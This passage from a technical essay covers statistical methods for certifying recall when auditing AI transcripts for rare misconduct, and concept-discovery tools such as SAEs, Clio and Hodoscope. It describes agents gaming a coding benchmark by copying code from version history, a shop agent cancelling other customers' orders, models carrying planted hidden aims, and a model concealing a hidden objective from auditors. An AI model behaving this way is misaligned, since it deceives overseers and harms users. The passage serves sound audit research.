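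The simple two-pool estimate, without bounds, tends to be too high when the samples are small. Webber describes a search that flagged 2,000 documents, 1,000 of them relevant, and left 3,000 relevant ones among 100,000 others, so true recall is 25%. With 100 labels from each pool, the estimate averages 31%, because samples that happen to contain very few or none of the missed documents produce very high estimates. Webber found that giving about a fifth of the labels to the flagged set and the rest to the unflagged pool keeps the interval close to its narrowest. Reviewers should mix the two samples before labelling, as the *Broiler Chicken* order requires, or they may judge borderline documents differently in each.

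The countdown method estimates the total number of relevant documents before the search begins. Reviewers label a random sample, multiply its prevalence by the size of the corpus, and then measure their progress against the result. This estimate is imprecise even when prevalence is high. In an example from e-Discovery Team's *In Legal Search Exact Recall Can Never Be Known* (2014), 384 of 1,534 documents sampled from a million are relevant, which suggests a total of about 250,000, give or take 25,000. If the reviewers then found 240,000 relevant documents, their estimated recall would range from 87% to an impossible 107%.

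Rare behaviour makes this much worse. A sample of 1,000 from the example corpus would contain two instances on average. If it contained only one, the estimated total would be 100, and the 160 instances found would imply a recall of 160%. That error is obvious, but auditors who stopped after finding 100 instances would report perfect recall when they had found only half. e-Discovery Team used early samples to calculate recall, but gave this up as too unreliable except in small cases.

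A related method, eRecall, estimates the total and the misses by sampling, then divides the misses by the total and subtracts the result from 1. Dimm shows that it needs as many labels as the direct method to reach the same certainty. Grossman and Cormack had simulated such ratio methods with 770 labels at 1% prevalence, and Dimm reports that the estimates were off by 25 percentage points or more.

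### Why low elusion is not high recall

Elusion equals prevalence multiplied by the share of instances missed, divided by the share of the corpus left unflagged. When the search flags only a small part of the corpus, the divisor is close to 1, so elusion is roughly prevalence × (1 − recall). At 1% prevalence, such a search has an elusion of about 1% even if it finds no instances, which sounds like a good result.

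To turn a limit on misses into a recall guarantee, an auditor also needs a lower limit on how common instances are. If misses make up at most a share u of the corpus and instances make up at least a share a, recall is at least 1 − u/a. With u at 0.5% and a at 1%, this gives the 50% guarantee of the earlier example. In the example corpus, where prevalence is 0.2%, the same limit on misses guarantees nothing, because it would allow every instance to be missed.

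This confusion may have affected the *Biomet* ruling that further searching would add little. The Future Society/IEEE's *Model Protocol of Electronically Stored Information (ESI)*, a 2023 set of guidelines for lawyers, traces this conclusion to figures given only as percentages. Biomet's lawyers had told the judge that between 0.55% and 1.33% of the rejected documents were relevant. That is between 85,800 and 207,480 documents, out of an estimated 267,150 to 481,650 relevant documents in the whole collection.

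The guidelines therefore call for samples from both sides of any filter, and for totals instead of percentages. Missing 1,000 relevant documents is a good result if the filter kept 10,000 and a poor one if it kept 2,000. They do not require a recall figure for keyword filters, because prevalence is usually very low at that stage. The margins of error would be wide, and a party might collect fewer documents to narrow them. A developer could likewise narrow its margins by leaving whole categories of transcripts out of its audit.

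### How the usual margins of error go wrong

Many recall estimates come with a confidence interval based on the normal distribution, the symmetrical bell curve. Webber tested such intervals on simulated corpora modelled on those of the TREC Legal Track, a series of research exercises in legal search. The simulated corpora held between half a million and 50 million documents, of which between 0.3% and 11.5% were relevant. For each corpus, Webber drew repeated samples, calculated a 95% interval from each and counted how many intervals contained the true recall.

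| Method for a 95% interval | Share of intervals containing the true recall | Average width, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Recall treated as a simple proportion | 70% | 13 |
| Normal approximation | 86% | 23 |
| Normal, after adding 1 to each count | 90% | 27 |
| Normal, after adding 2 to each count | 83% | 24 |
| Beta-binomial, Webber's recommendation | 95% | 28 |

An interval that should fail one time in 20 failed about one time in seven on average, and the normal approximation did far worse in some corpora. This is partly because it estimates uncertainty from the variation within the sample. If the unflagged sample contains nothing relevant, it has no variation, so the estimated recall is 100% plus or minus zero. This result is more likely with a small sample, so teams have an incentive to check less of their own work.

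The normal approximation also makes the interval symmetrical, although recall cannot exceed 100%. For one team in the 2009 TREC exercise, with an estimated recall of 78%, it gave an interval of 49% to 107%, even though the team had missed several documents that the organisers knew were relevant. Webber's method gave 45% to 93%.

That method infers a range of plausible totals for each pool from its sample, draws pairs of totals at random from the two ranges, and calculates the recall for each pair. The resulting interval contains the true recall 95% of the time on average across many corpora, but it can do so less often in a particular corpus. A recall guarantee has to reach its stated confidence in every corpus. Webber left such guarantees to future work, and the two-pool bound of Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari now provides one. Methods that guarantee coverage are somewhat conservative. In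 Webber's tests of simple proportions with samples of 20, the exact binomial interval contained the true value 97.7% of the time instead of 95%.

### The conditions that the guarantee needs

The exact bounds depend on two assumptions besides random sampling. First, the team must freeze the search, or a list of candidate searches, before anyone sees the certification labels. Suppose the sample of 3,000 contains one instance that the search missed, and guaranteed recall is 51%. The team writes a new rule that catches this instance and recalculates with the same sample, which now contains no misses. Guaranteed recall rises to 62%, although the search may have gained only one instance out of 200 and left the other 39 missed instances in the pool.

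Even learning whether the search passed gives the team some information about where instances lie. If the team changes the search in response, it can use the old labels to design the new version, but it must certify that version with a fresh sample or a sequential method planned in advance.

Second, the labels must be correct. A labeller who overlooks the single instance in that sample raises the guaranteed figure by the same 11 points. The calculation also assumes a definition of an instance, so it cannot show whether the auditors chose a good one.

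### What concept tools can add before the freeze

Neither condition limits how the team builds its search. The team can use keywords, clusters, SAE features or guesswork, as long as it finishes before anyone opens the certification labels. Concept-discovery tools are still useful because any misses they find at the design stage move into the flagged set.

Suppose such a tool finds 30 of the 40 missed instances in the example corpus. The search has then found 190 instances and missed ten, and the chance that a sample of 3,000 unflagged transcripts contains no missed instances rises from 29% to about 74%. Most of the benefit comes from this higher chance, since the recall guaranteed by such a sample rises only from 62% to about 66%.

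A team can also wait until after certification to choose how many detectors to use. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari consider a search that adds detectors in a fixed order, each flagging more items. The team names several stopping points in advance and certifies them together, splitting the permitted error among them. In their example, three versions flag 15%, 30% and 38% of a corpus, and a sample of 300 from each unflagged pool contains nothing relevant. The certified limits on misses are 1.16%, 0.95% and 0.84% of the corpus. If the target is 1%, the team can choose the second version and avoid reading the extra 8% that the third would flag. The detectors could also be concepts, added in order of how promising they look.

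A concept tool that directed auditors to suspicious parts of the unflagged pool could not greatly reduce the number of labels needed for a clean certificate. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari also proved that choosing each item based on earlier labels cannot reduce the number of labels needed from that pool by more than a constant factor.

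## Stopping a search without spoiling the recall estimate

The exact bounds assume that a team has finished its search before it opens the certification labels. Many reviews instead have one phase, in which people keep reading and retraining the software until someone decides to stop. The team wants to stop when it reaches its recall target, so it has to estimate recall during the search. Lewis and colleagues write that the lack of a valid stopping rule has held back one-phase reviews. The US Justice Department's model agreement for antitrust cases covers only two-phase reviews, in which the team finishes training a classifier before it reads most of what the classifier selects.

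### Why the first passing estimate is too high

Teams often check progress against a control set. After each batch, the team calculates what share of the control set's relevant documents the search has reached, and it stops the first time this share meets the target. Because the estimate varies above and below the true recall during the review, the team is more likely to stop on an overestimate than on an underestimate. Statisticians call this sequential bias. Bagdouri, Webber and colleagues (2013), in *Towards Minimizing the Annotation Cost of Certified Text Classification*, criticize several commercial products for making this mistake too easy by plotting the estimate during training.

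Lewis and colleagues show the bias in a case with no other source of error. Every document in a large collection is relevant and the goal is 50% recall, so reviewers should stop exactly halfway through. They draw ten documents at random beforehand and stop when they reach the fifth sampled document. The ten documents divide the collection into 11 stretches of equal average length, so the fifth is, on average, 5/11 of the way through, and expected recall at stopping is about 45%. For a sample of n documents, expected recall is ½ × n/(n + 1), which is 49.5% when n is 100.

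The average understates how often the rule fails. The reviewers stop too early whenever five or more of the ten sampled documents lie in the first half of the collection, which happens 62% of the time.

### Fixing the stopping point in advance

As a remedy, Lewis and colleagues propose estimating the stopping point itself. If the relevant documents are lined up in the order in which the search would find them, the search reaches 80% recall four-fifths of the way along the line. This point is the 0.8 quantile, which standard methods can estimate from a random sample.

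One such method gives a point estimate. In the example, it puts the halfway mark midway between the fifth and sixth sampled documents, which is on average 5.5/11, or exactly half, of the way through. Reviewers must reach the sixth document to calculate this estimate, but the method never requires more than one extra sampled document.

For a guarantee, Lewis and colleagues derive the Quantile Binomial Confidence Bound (QBCB) rule. Let r be the number of relevant documents in the sample, t the recall target and j the number of sampled documents that the search must find before it stops. The search stops too early only if at least j of the r documents lie in the part of the line before recall reaches t. Each has a chance of at most t of lying there, so the probability of stopping too early is at most

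P(X ≥ j) = Σ C(r, k) tᵏ (1 − t)ʳ⁻ᵏ, summed from k = j to r,

where X is the number of sampled documents in that part and C(r, k) is the number of ways to choose k documents from r. The team picks the smallest j that keeps this probability to 5% or less.

With a recall target of 80% and 13 sampled documents, stopping only after finding all 13 still leaves a 5.5% (0.8¹³) risk of missing the target, which is too high. With 14, the risk is 4.4%. With larger samples, the team can stop before finding every sampled document.

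| Relevant documents in the sample | Stop after finding | Average recall at stopping | Chance that recall exceeds 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 14 | 93% | 51% |
| 30 | 28 | 90% | 19% |
| 158 | 135 | 85% | under 0.01% |

All three rows have the same guarantee of at least 80% recall at 95% confidence. The average recall is j/(r + 1), by the same reasoning that gave 5/11.

The rule avoids sequential bias because j depends only on the sample size, the target and the confidence level. The team fixes j before the search begins and never compares a changing estimate with a threshold. The team can find documents by keyword, classifier, concept or tip, in any order, as long as neither the searchers nor the software has access to information about which documents are in the sample.

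Cormack and Grossman had already proposed a simpler version, the Target rule, in *Engineering Quality and Reliability in Technology-Assisted Review* (2016). The team draws documents at random until it has ten relevant ones, then searches until it has found all ten. They proved that this gives at least 70% recall with 95% confidence. Lewis and colleagues identify the rule as a special case of QBCB and calculate that nine documents are enough for this guarantee, while ten support a recall target of slightly over 74%. Because the team has to find every sampled document, if a reviewer wrongly marks an irrelevant one as relevant, the search may have to run almost to the end of the collection to reach it.

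### Why a larger sample can cost less

Passing the recall target adds a lot of reading, and each additional point of recall takes more than the last because relevant documents lie further apart towards the bottom of a ranking. In the all-relevant example, reviewers using QBCB must find nine of the ten sampled documents to be 95% sure of 50% recall, which means reading 82% of the collection on average. A larger sample takes more labelling but lets them stop closer to the target.

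Lewis and colleagues measured this trade-off on nine subject categories in a collection of about 160,000 Reuters news stories, with a target of 80% recall. They drew 100 random samples of each size and, for each run, totaled the documents in the sample and those read during the search. In one category of medium frequency and difficulty, the largest total with 14 relevant documents in the sample was 14 times the largest total with 30. In a common category that was hard to classify, the run with the largest total at 14 went through 759 of the 805 batches before stopping. The worst-case total in that category was lowest with 129 relevant documents in the sample.

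The number of relevant documents in the sample has to be chosen with care. With 21, a team must still find all of them, and in most categories this took more review work than using 14. The work fell with 22, because the team can then leave one unfound.

Stories about Algeria were an exception. They made up only 0.24% of the collection, so finding each one by random sampling meant labelling about 410 irrelevant documents. The classifier found all of them within 6,400 documents, so overshooting added few labels and the smallest sample required the fewest labels overall. A small sample would also suit rare misconduct that a classifier can detect easily. If the misconduct is both rare and hard to detect, sampling and overshooting both require many labels.

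### Testing what is left

Many teams instead review until new finds become scarce, sample the unread documents, and stop if the sample contains nothing relevant. Otherwise they add the sample to the training data, continue reviewing, and test again later. A single accept-on-zero test like this is valid, but Dimm calculated that it fails most good searches, so teams will often want to repeat it.

Repeating the test undermines the guarantee, even with a new sample each time. Under Dimm's version, a search with 70% recall has a 2.5% chance of passing. If recall stays at 70% and the team tests the search ten times, the chance of at least one pass is 1 − 0.975¹⁰, or 22%. In a real review the search should improve between tests, but every test taken while recall is below the target adds another chance of a false pass. The *Broiler Chicken* protocol has the same weakness because it doesn't adjust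 the estimate for repeated tests.

Researchers who compile systematic reviews, which try to gather every study on a question, have developed a more careful test of the remainder. *Statistical stopping criteria for automated screening in systematic reviews* (Callaghan and Müller-Hansen, 2020) describes a procedure in which reviewers first follow a classifier's ranking and then read the remaining documents in random order. After each random draw, they calculate the smallest number of relevant documents that must have been left when they switched to random order if recall is still below the target. They then use the hypergeometric distribution to calculate the chance of having found so few of those documents in the random draws. They stop once this chance falls below 5%.

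The test takes many random draws when few documents are relevant. In one collection of 5,999 studies, 47 were relevant and the target was 95% recall. The search met the target once it had found 45, but 5,029 studies remained unread. To confirm the result, the reviewers had to rule out that three or more of those were relevant, which takes about 3,200 random draws without finding a relevant study. In another collection, they had to rule out 13 relevant studies among 3,369, which takes about 700 such draws.

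Because this procedure tests after every document, sequential bias could affect it too. Callaghan and Müller-Hansen acknowledge that they did not formally address multiple testing, but they simulated a million samples in each of six scenarios, and the share of searches that stopped too early stayed within 0.2 percentage points of 5%. On 21 real collections, the random-order test missed the 95% target in 3.3% of runs and reduced reading by 15% on average. The bias therefore appears small in the conditions they tried, but these results would not satisfy a court or regulator that wanted a proof.

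Lewis, Gray and Noel (2023), in *Confidence Sequences for Evaluating One-Phase Technology-Assisted Review*, present a method for estimating recall repeatedly during a review. An ordinary 95% confidence interval is reliable for only one look at the data. A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one for each point in the review, with a 95% chance that all of them contain the true recall. The team can check recall whenever it likes, stop for any reason, and even train the classifier on the evaluation documents without invalidating the intervals. The method needs a larger sample, which Lewis, Gray and Noel consider practical only for large reviews.

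### Rules of thumb

Heuristic rules stop the search when its progress follows a familiar pattern. They need few or no extra labels, but they don't guarantee recall. One common rule is to stop after 50 irrelevant documents in a row. In tests by Callaghan and Müller-Hansen, it saved 41% of the reading but missed the 95% recall target in 39% of runs. The countdown method, which uses a random sample but ignores the sample's margin of error, missed the target about as often, and its most common result was no work saved.

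Better heuristics can perform well on average. Cormack and Grossman also tested a "knee" rule, based on the point where the curve of relevant documents found against documents read bends most sharply. Reviewers stop when relevant documents are at least six times as dense before the bend as after it, or at a higher ratio if they have found fewer than 150 relevant documents. Over 555 search topics in eight collections, the knee rule reached 70% recall on 93% to 100% of topics, depending on the collection. The Target rule did so on 89% to 100% of topics, with its lowest figure in a collection where some topics had as few as four relevant documents. In that collection, reviewers using the knee rule had to read about 7,600 documents per topic on average, compared with 170,000 for the Target rule.

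These results depend on the software ranking relevant documents ahead of others. That assumption is risky in a model audit, where unfamiliar misconduct may rank near the bottom. The curve would flatten once reviewers had found the familiar kinds, whether or not unfamiliar kinds remained further down.

Newer work has made stopping rules more flexible without removing this dependence. In *A Generalised and Adaptable Reinforcement Learning Stopping Method*, Bin-Hezam (2025) trained a single model to decide when to stop for several recall targets, and it performed well against other methods on six benchmark datasets. Such results are evidence about similar collections, but they do not bound the error on a new corpus of transcripts the way a random sample from that corpus would.

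Two papers question whether recall should determine when a search stops. *Confidence-Based Stopping Methods for Systematic Reviews* (2026) proposes stopping when the evidence is sufficient for the decision the review is meant to inform, since further reading may not change the answer. *Decision-Theoretic Stopping Rules for Document Screening* (2026) adds the decision-maker's costs and attitude to risk, and criticises QBCB for certifying recall without considering the cost of achieving it. An auditor who has already found grounds to delay a model's release could reasonably stop on this basis. Approving the release is harder to justify this way, because that decision depends on what the search has not found.

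### When an auditor adds a concept

If auditors read the misses in a certification sample and add a concept that catches them, they can no longer use that sample for a guarantee. Reusing it is worse than repeating a test on new samples, because any search will pass on the old sample after enough patches. Suppose a search has missed 1,000 instances in an unflagged pool of 99,000 transcripts. A random sample of 3,000 would contain about 30 of them. In the worst case, the auditors add concepts that catch those 30 and no others. The sample then contains no misses, and the usual formula gives an upper bound of just under 100 misses in the pool, although 970 remain. Real concepts would usually catch other instances too, and reading misses is a good way to improve a search, but auditors can't use the old sample to measure the improvement.

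Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari describe drawing a fresh sample as the simplest remedy. This makes the new test valid on its own, but it does not protect against auditors who keep revising their search until it passes. If an inadequate search has a 5% chance of passing each test, it has a 23% chance of passing at least one of five.

To control the error over all rounds, the auditors can divide it among them in advance, a method called error spending. They might allow an error of 2.5% in the first round, 1.25% in the second, and half the previous round's error in each later round, so that the total never exceeds 5%. This takes modestly more labeling. A single test at 5% needs a clean sample of 2,995 labels to limit elusion to 0.1%, while the first round of this plan needs 3,688, the second needs 4,380, and each later round needs about 700 more than the one before. The auditors still have to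 label a new sample after every failed test.

Auditors can avoid dividing the error among tests if they prepare several versions of a search in advance. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari consider versions that each add detectors to the last, with a preset target for missed instances. The auditors test each version at the full 5% error, from broadest to narrowest, until one fails, then use the last that passed. A narrower version misses at least as many instances as a broader one, so they can end up with an inadequate version only by wrongly passing the broadest inadequate one, and that single test has a 5% chance of error. If they tested from narrowest to broadest and stopped at the first pass, each inadequate version they tested would add another chance of error.

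In the earlier example of three versions with clean samples, auditors who split the error needed the second version, which flagged 30% of the corpus, to meet the 1% target. If they tested from broad to narrow instead, they could use the first version, which flagged 15% and has a limit of about 0.85% at the full 5% error, so they would have half as much to review. They could not use the result to support a different target chosen later.

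Auditors can also reduce the risk of needing a second round. Bagdouri and colleagues recommend using any convenient method, even a biased one, to judge when a classifier is ready, and only then choosing the size of a certification sample and using it once. A classifier well above the target can pass with a small sample, but a classifier barely above it needs a large sample. Further work on the search can therefore save more certification labels than it requires.

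These safeguards depend on counting every round. A developer that reported only its final, successful test would appear to have a valid guarantee. An outside evaluator could prevent this by drawing the samples, withholding the labels until the developer submits a frozen search, and recording every failed attempt.

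## The view that concept discovery finds what nobody thought to look for

Auditors can use a random sample to certify a search only for behaviour they have already defined, so advocates of concept discovery see the definition as the weak point of an audit. They want software to list the patterns in a corpus before anyone decides what to count.

### Concepts as inputs and as outputs

*Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026) argues that SAEs may be poor tools for acting on concepts people can already name, but are powerful ones for discovering concepts they can't. For example, deciding whether a text mentions dogs starts from a named concept, while finding out what makes people click on a headline ends with one.

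Peng and colleagues wrote in response to a run of bad results for SAEs. Two large evaluations in 2025 found that SAEs did not beat simple baselines at detecting named concepts or steering a model towards them, and Google DeepMind's interpretability team then gave SAE research a lower priority. Peng and colleagues accept these findings. An SAE only approximates the activations it reconstructs, so a classifier that reads the original activations has more information. But a classifier needs someone to specify what it should detect, so it cannot produce a list of candidate concepts by itself.

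"Unknown" here means only that the researcher cannot say in advance which concept will answer the question, though the concept itself may be familiar. The false police tip was probably unknown in this sense.

Discovery can also work with unreliable features. Once a tool has proposed a concept in words, people or language models can label texts for that concept directly, without using the feature it came from. A feature that responds to only half the relevant texts may still suggest the right concept, even though it makes a bad detector. Labeling can expose a bad proposal, but auditors cannot use it to find concepts that the tool never proposed.

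### How a sparse autoencoder produces concepts

An SAE starts from a vector x. This may hold a language model's activations at one token (a word or part of a word), or it may be an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a whole text. The encoder turns x into a vector of features, z:

z = ReLU(TopK(W(x − b) + c))

W is a matrix of weights, b and c are vectors of offsets, and training sets all three. TopK keeps the K largest entries and sets the rest to zero, and ReLU does the same to any negative entries that remain. An SAE may have tens of thousands of features, but this sparsity constraint allows at most K of them to be active at once. A decoder then tries to rebuild the input from those few:

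x̂ = Vz + d

Training adjusts the weights and offsets to minimise the reconstruction loss, ‖x̂ − x‖², the squared distance between the rebuilt vector and the original. Some SAEs replace TopK with a penalty, λ‖z‖₁, added to the loss. The penalty grows with the total size of the features, so a larger λ leaves more of them at zero.

The SAE's training loss does not measure whether features are meaningful. Features tend to match concepts because a large corpus covers many ideas while any one text contains few, so the SAE usually does best when each feature stands for something that recurs. A rare behaviour that appears in a handful of texts out of millions barely affects the average error that training minimises, so the SAE may never form a feature for it.

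The features of a trained SAE are identified only by number. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) labels each feature by giving a language model ten phrases that activate it and ten that don't, and asking what the activating phrases have in common. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a common way to check such labels. A model is given only the label and predicts where in a new text the feature will be active. The label is judged by how closely these predictions match the real activations.

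A feature can respond to the same idea expressed in different words, which is what Blair and Maron's lawyers needed. Peng and colleagues give an example from speeches in the US Congress. A language model labelled one feature as criticism of Congress for inaction. That feature was active on both a call to "stop the rhetoric and take action" and a complaint that colleagues wanted to spend more money and "kick the can".

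Jiang and colleagues use a single "reader" model, Llama 3.3 70B, to process text from any source. For each text, they keep the highest activation of each of the SAE's roughly 65,000 features. An auditor who does this learns about the transcripts but nothing directly about the internals of the model that wrote them.

The SAE search chooses the features whose labels best match a query and ranks texts by a weighted sum of those features' scores. For the query "model stuck in repetitive loop", an ordinary embedding search returned a text about that problem, while the SAE search returned one that kept repeating the same French words.

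The list of features may be missing some of the harmful ones, which an auditor most needs. Jiang and colleagues found labels for 61,521 of the 65,536 features, and suggest that the rest may lack labels because Goodfire, which built the SAE, had removed "a significant portion of harmful features".

### From features to testable sentences

*Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* (Movva, Peng and colleagues, 2025) introduces HypotheSAEs, a discovery method that the same five researchers built before they wrote the position paper. They start with a set of texts and an outcome for each, such as whether a headline drew more clicks than an alternative. They train an SAE on embeddings of the texts, then fit a Lasso regression, which predicts the outcome from all the SAE's features at once but penalises large coefficients. The penalty sets most coefficients to exactly zero, and the researchers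 adjust it until a chosen number of features, such as 20, remain.

A language model then compares texts that activate a feature strongly with texts that activate it weakly, and proposes phrases that distinguish the two groups. The researchers keep the phrase that best matches the feature on 200 sampled texts. Finally, a model applies the phrase to texts held back from the earlier steps, and the researchers use a regression to test whether the phrase still predicts the outcome.

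In the headline data, asking the reader a question directly predicted fewer clicks, and mentioning being surprised or shocked predicted more. Both claims passed a test that 15 of the 60 candidates from three datasets failed.

Movva and colleagues also proved how much predictive power a feature can lose when a phrase replaces it. Suppose 40% of the transcripts that activate a feature led to a complaint, against 10% of the others. The feature's separation score, S(feature), is the difference, 0.30. For an outcome between 0 and 1,

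S(phrase) ≥ S(feature) − δ.

When a feature and a phrase each apply to few texts, δ is roughly 1 minus the smaller of two shares: the share of texts activating the feature that fit the phrase, and the share of texts fitting the phrase that activate the feature. If both shares are at least 90%, the phrase must have a separation score of about 0.20 or more. This guarantee covers how well a phrase describes a feature, not how many instances a search has found.

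In an audit, the outcome could be a user's complaint, a failed task or the version of the model. If a newer version received more coding work, features for computer code would predict "newer version" and displace more interesting features. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) adapts the selection step to account for such known differences. Features for rare behaviour are harder to keep, because a feature that is active in five transcripts out of a million improves the overall prediction so little that the penalty will usually remove it.

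### Clusters of conversations

Other tools group summaries instead of using SAEs. Anthropic built one such system, *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024), to study how people use Claude. A language model summarises one aspect of each conversation, such as the task the user set, and an embedding model turns the summary into a vector. The k-means algorithm then assigns each vector to the nearest of a chosen number of cluster centres. A language model reads samples from each cluster and writes a title and description, and Clio arranges the clusters in a hierarchy for analysts to browse.

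Processing 100,000 conversations cost $48.81. At that rate, Anthropic could cover the 481 million transcripts in its September search for about $235,000, although long agent runs would cost more than chats.

Clio revealed a large cluster of conversations in which many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but the coordination between accounts did, so Anthropic removed them. An audit that counts single transcripts as instances would miss this kind of misconduct even with perfect recall.

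Clio normally discards clusters that contain too few conversations or accounts, to protect users' privacy, which can remove rare behaviour. Anthropic does not apply this threshold in safety investigations, but rare behaviour can still be hard to see because k-means assigns every conversation to a cluster. One conversation about breaking into a network could be grouped with thousands about network administration, under a title that describes only the latter. Tamkin and colleagues warn that Clio is not useful for finding "a single example of extreme misuse" and cannot prove that a behaviour is absent.

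Newer tools let users ask more specific questions, but users still have to think of them. Transluce's *Analysis Plans*, part of the documentation for the transcript-analysis tool Docent, describes a workflow in which a model answers a question about every transcript and a later step groups the answers. In an example from Transluce's *Docent Agent*, the user asks for "prevalent" ways an agent fails, meaning ones common in the dataset. That question suits a developer fixing a product better than an auditor looking for a rare disaster.

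Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan (2026), in *Hodoscope*, look for differences between groups of transcripts, such as those from different models on the same test. A language model summarises each action in two lines, one for what the agent did and one for why, leaving out the names of particular files and projects. The tool embeds the summaries and places them on a two-dimensional map. At each point p, it calculates

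Δ(p) = f(p) − g(p),

where f is the density of one group's actions and g is the average density of the other groups' actions. The tool ranks actions higher where Δ is large, and also favours actions far from those already on the list, so that reviewers don't read one near-duplicate after another.

Zhong and colleagues used this method to find a previously unknown flaw in Commit0, a benchmark that asks agents to rewrite code removed from a project. Agents could copy the original code from the project's version history. After the benchmark's maintainers fixed the flaw, one model's score fell from 50% to 18.8%.

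A language model may miss such conduct even when asked to look for anything suspicious. Zhong and colleagues showed Claude Opus 4.6 a similar action from another benchmark, and it called the action "a routine investigation step". It recognised the problem only after they gave it a report describing the exploit.

Hodoscope depends on a well-chosen comparison, because behaviour equally common in every group stands out less. Zhong and colleagues add that misconduct in a single run may form no visible cluster. The version-history exploit they rediscovered accounted for 2% of the model's actions in the benchmark where they found it, and the break-ins in Anthropic's September search were far rarer.

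### Comparing a model's internals with those of its peers

*Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (Wu and Che, 2026) compares the audited model's activations with those of other models. Wu and Che train one SAE on a panel of four models. A single encoder takes all four models' activations on the same text and produces shared features. Each model has its own decoder, which rebuilds that model's activations from the shared features. Auditors need to interpret these features only once.

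To audit a fifth model, Wu and Che freeze the shared features, a, and fit a linear decoder, D, that rebuilds the new model's activations, h, as closely as possible. The part it cannot rebuild is the residual:

r = h − Da

They then train a second SAE on r. Its features describe what the panel's features did not capture, so an auditor can start with what is unusual about the new model.

Wu and Che tested this by giving two models hidden aims, such as promoting a fictional dessert brand or defending Ptolemy's theory of planetary motion. The feature for the planted aim ranked first in all six runs. But the ranking came from comparing the models' answers on prompts that triggered the aim with their answers on prompts that didn't, so an auditor who didn't know the aim would first have to find prompts that triggered it.

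Wu and Che also studied Qwen-2.5, a model in which they had planted nothing. The residual contained a group of features about emergency powers, media suspensions and law and order. When they suppressed these features, the model refused 64% of political test prompts, down from 100%. They describe this as "not a recall measurement", since nobody knows what else there was to find. The method also treats anything the whole panel shares as normal, so if all four models flattered their users, flattery would probably not appear in the residual.

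A newer method might make activations easier to read by converting them directly into text. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* describes this method and gives an example in which the text showed that Claude had planned to end a line of verse with "rabbit" before writing it.

### Concept search in e-discovery

Vendors of "concept searching" made similar promises to lawyers about two decades ago. In June 2007, John Facciola, a federal magistrate judge in Washington, ordered the parties in a disability-discrimination case to agree on how to search a transit authority's backup tapes. He pointed them to scholars who argued that concept searching was "more likely to produce the most comprehensive results". According to Oard and colleagues, his was the first published opinion in which a judge suggested considering an alternative to an agreed list of keywords.

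Paul Grimm, a magistrate judge in Maryland, was more demanding in *Victor Stanley v. Creative Pipe* (2008). The defendants had used about 70 keywords to find confidential legal documents but still handed 165 of them to the other side. Grimm listed clustering and concept tools among the alternatives to keywords, but he did not treat any method as reliable in itself. He criticised the defendants for failing to show how they had chosen and checked their terms. He wrote that parties should be ready to support their chosen method with evidence from a qualified person.

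Oard and colleagues, who study search systems (information retrieval) and include one of the authors Facciola had cited, distrusted the terms themselves. They observed that writers used "keyword searching" almost entirely as an insult and "concept searching" almost entirely as praise, even though the techniques behind the two names overlapped. They found it alarming that a court might impose penalties according to which name applied. They wanted specific techniques to be tested within the whole process that used them.

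"Concept discovery" is open to the same objection. The term covers regression on SAE features, k-means clusters and residual dictionaries, which can fail in quite different ways, so a claim that one works is not evidence for the others. But auditors have an advantage over the lawyers of 2007, because the developers of these tools have published how they work, so outsiders can test them.

### One behaviour from transcript to flagged set

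Suppose an online shop has 100,000 transcripts of its customer-service agent. In 200 of them, the agent cancels another customer's pending order to free up an item that is running short for the customer it is serving. Nobody has thought to look for this, and it looks routine because cancelling orders is part of the agent's job. A random sample of 3,000 transcripts would contain about six instances, but reviewers labelling the sample for break-ins would mark them all as irrelevant.

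The auditors suspect that agents misbehave when they cannot finish a task, so they compare 4,000 runs in which the item had sold out with the other 96,000. The agent cancels another customer's order to free stock in 170 of the sold-out runs (about 4%) and in 30 of the others (0.03%). A language model summarises one of these actions as "Cancelled a different customer's order" and "For freeing stock to complete the current purchase". Similar summaries lie close together on the map, in an area where actions from sold-out runs are unusually dense. A reviewer opens a dozen of them and discovers the behaviour.

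The auditors can now define the behavior as the agent canceling or changing another customer's order without that person's consent. To search the whole corpus, they choose two SAE features by their labels, give them weights of 0.6 and 0.4, and score every transcript.

| What happens in the transcript | "Acting on another person's account" | "Cancelling an order" | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent cancels a stranger's order | 3.0 | 2.5 | 2.8 |
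| Customer cancels their own order | 0.0 | 3.5 | 1.4 |
| Agent postpones a stranger's delivery | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.6 |

Reviewers read the 1,000 highest-scoring transcripts and confirm 160 instances. The other 840 mostly involve customers cancelling their own orders. The search misses 40 instances, many of them postponed deliveries, which fit the definition but rank too low for anyone to read.

This list may be all the shop needs to start fixing its agent. According to the UK AI Security Institute's (UK AISI) guidance on transcript analysis, some findings justify action without any statistics. But the list ranks candidates by scores that are not probabilities, so adding up the scores below the cutoff would not show how many instances remain.

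Zhong and colleagues deliberately judge Hodoscope by how many actions a reviewer must read before reaching a confirmed problem, rather than by precision and recall. A tool that put one instance at the top of its list and missed the other 199 would score perfectly on their measure. To estimate how many instances they have missed, the shop's auditors still have to label a random sample of the 99,000 unflagged transcripts, using a definition they could not have written before the tool showed them the behaviour.

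## The view that counting transcripts cannot settle a safety claim

The shop's auditors could find all 200 cancelled orders and still not know what the agent will do next month with a newer model, different customers or permission to issue refunds. Recall concerns past events, but people deciding whether to release a model mostly want to know about future ones. Some critics argue that they cannot learn this from any search of the record.

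### The argument, premise by premise

*Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) reviews 21 governance instruments, including the EU's AI Act and California's SB-53. It concludes that governments increasingly want evidence that a model has no hidden objectives, while developers mostly supply tests of its behaviour.

1. "This model has no hidden objective" is a claim about the model, so it covers situations that have not arisen.
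2. A transcript records what the model did in one situation that did arise.
3. A model that conceals a hidden objective in every recorded situation leaves the same transcripts as a model without one.
4. Anything auditors calculate from the transcripts alone, including recall, is therefore the same for both models.
5. So no such calculation can show which model the auditors have.

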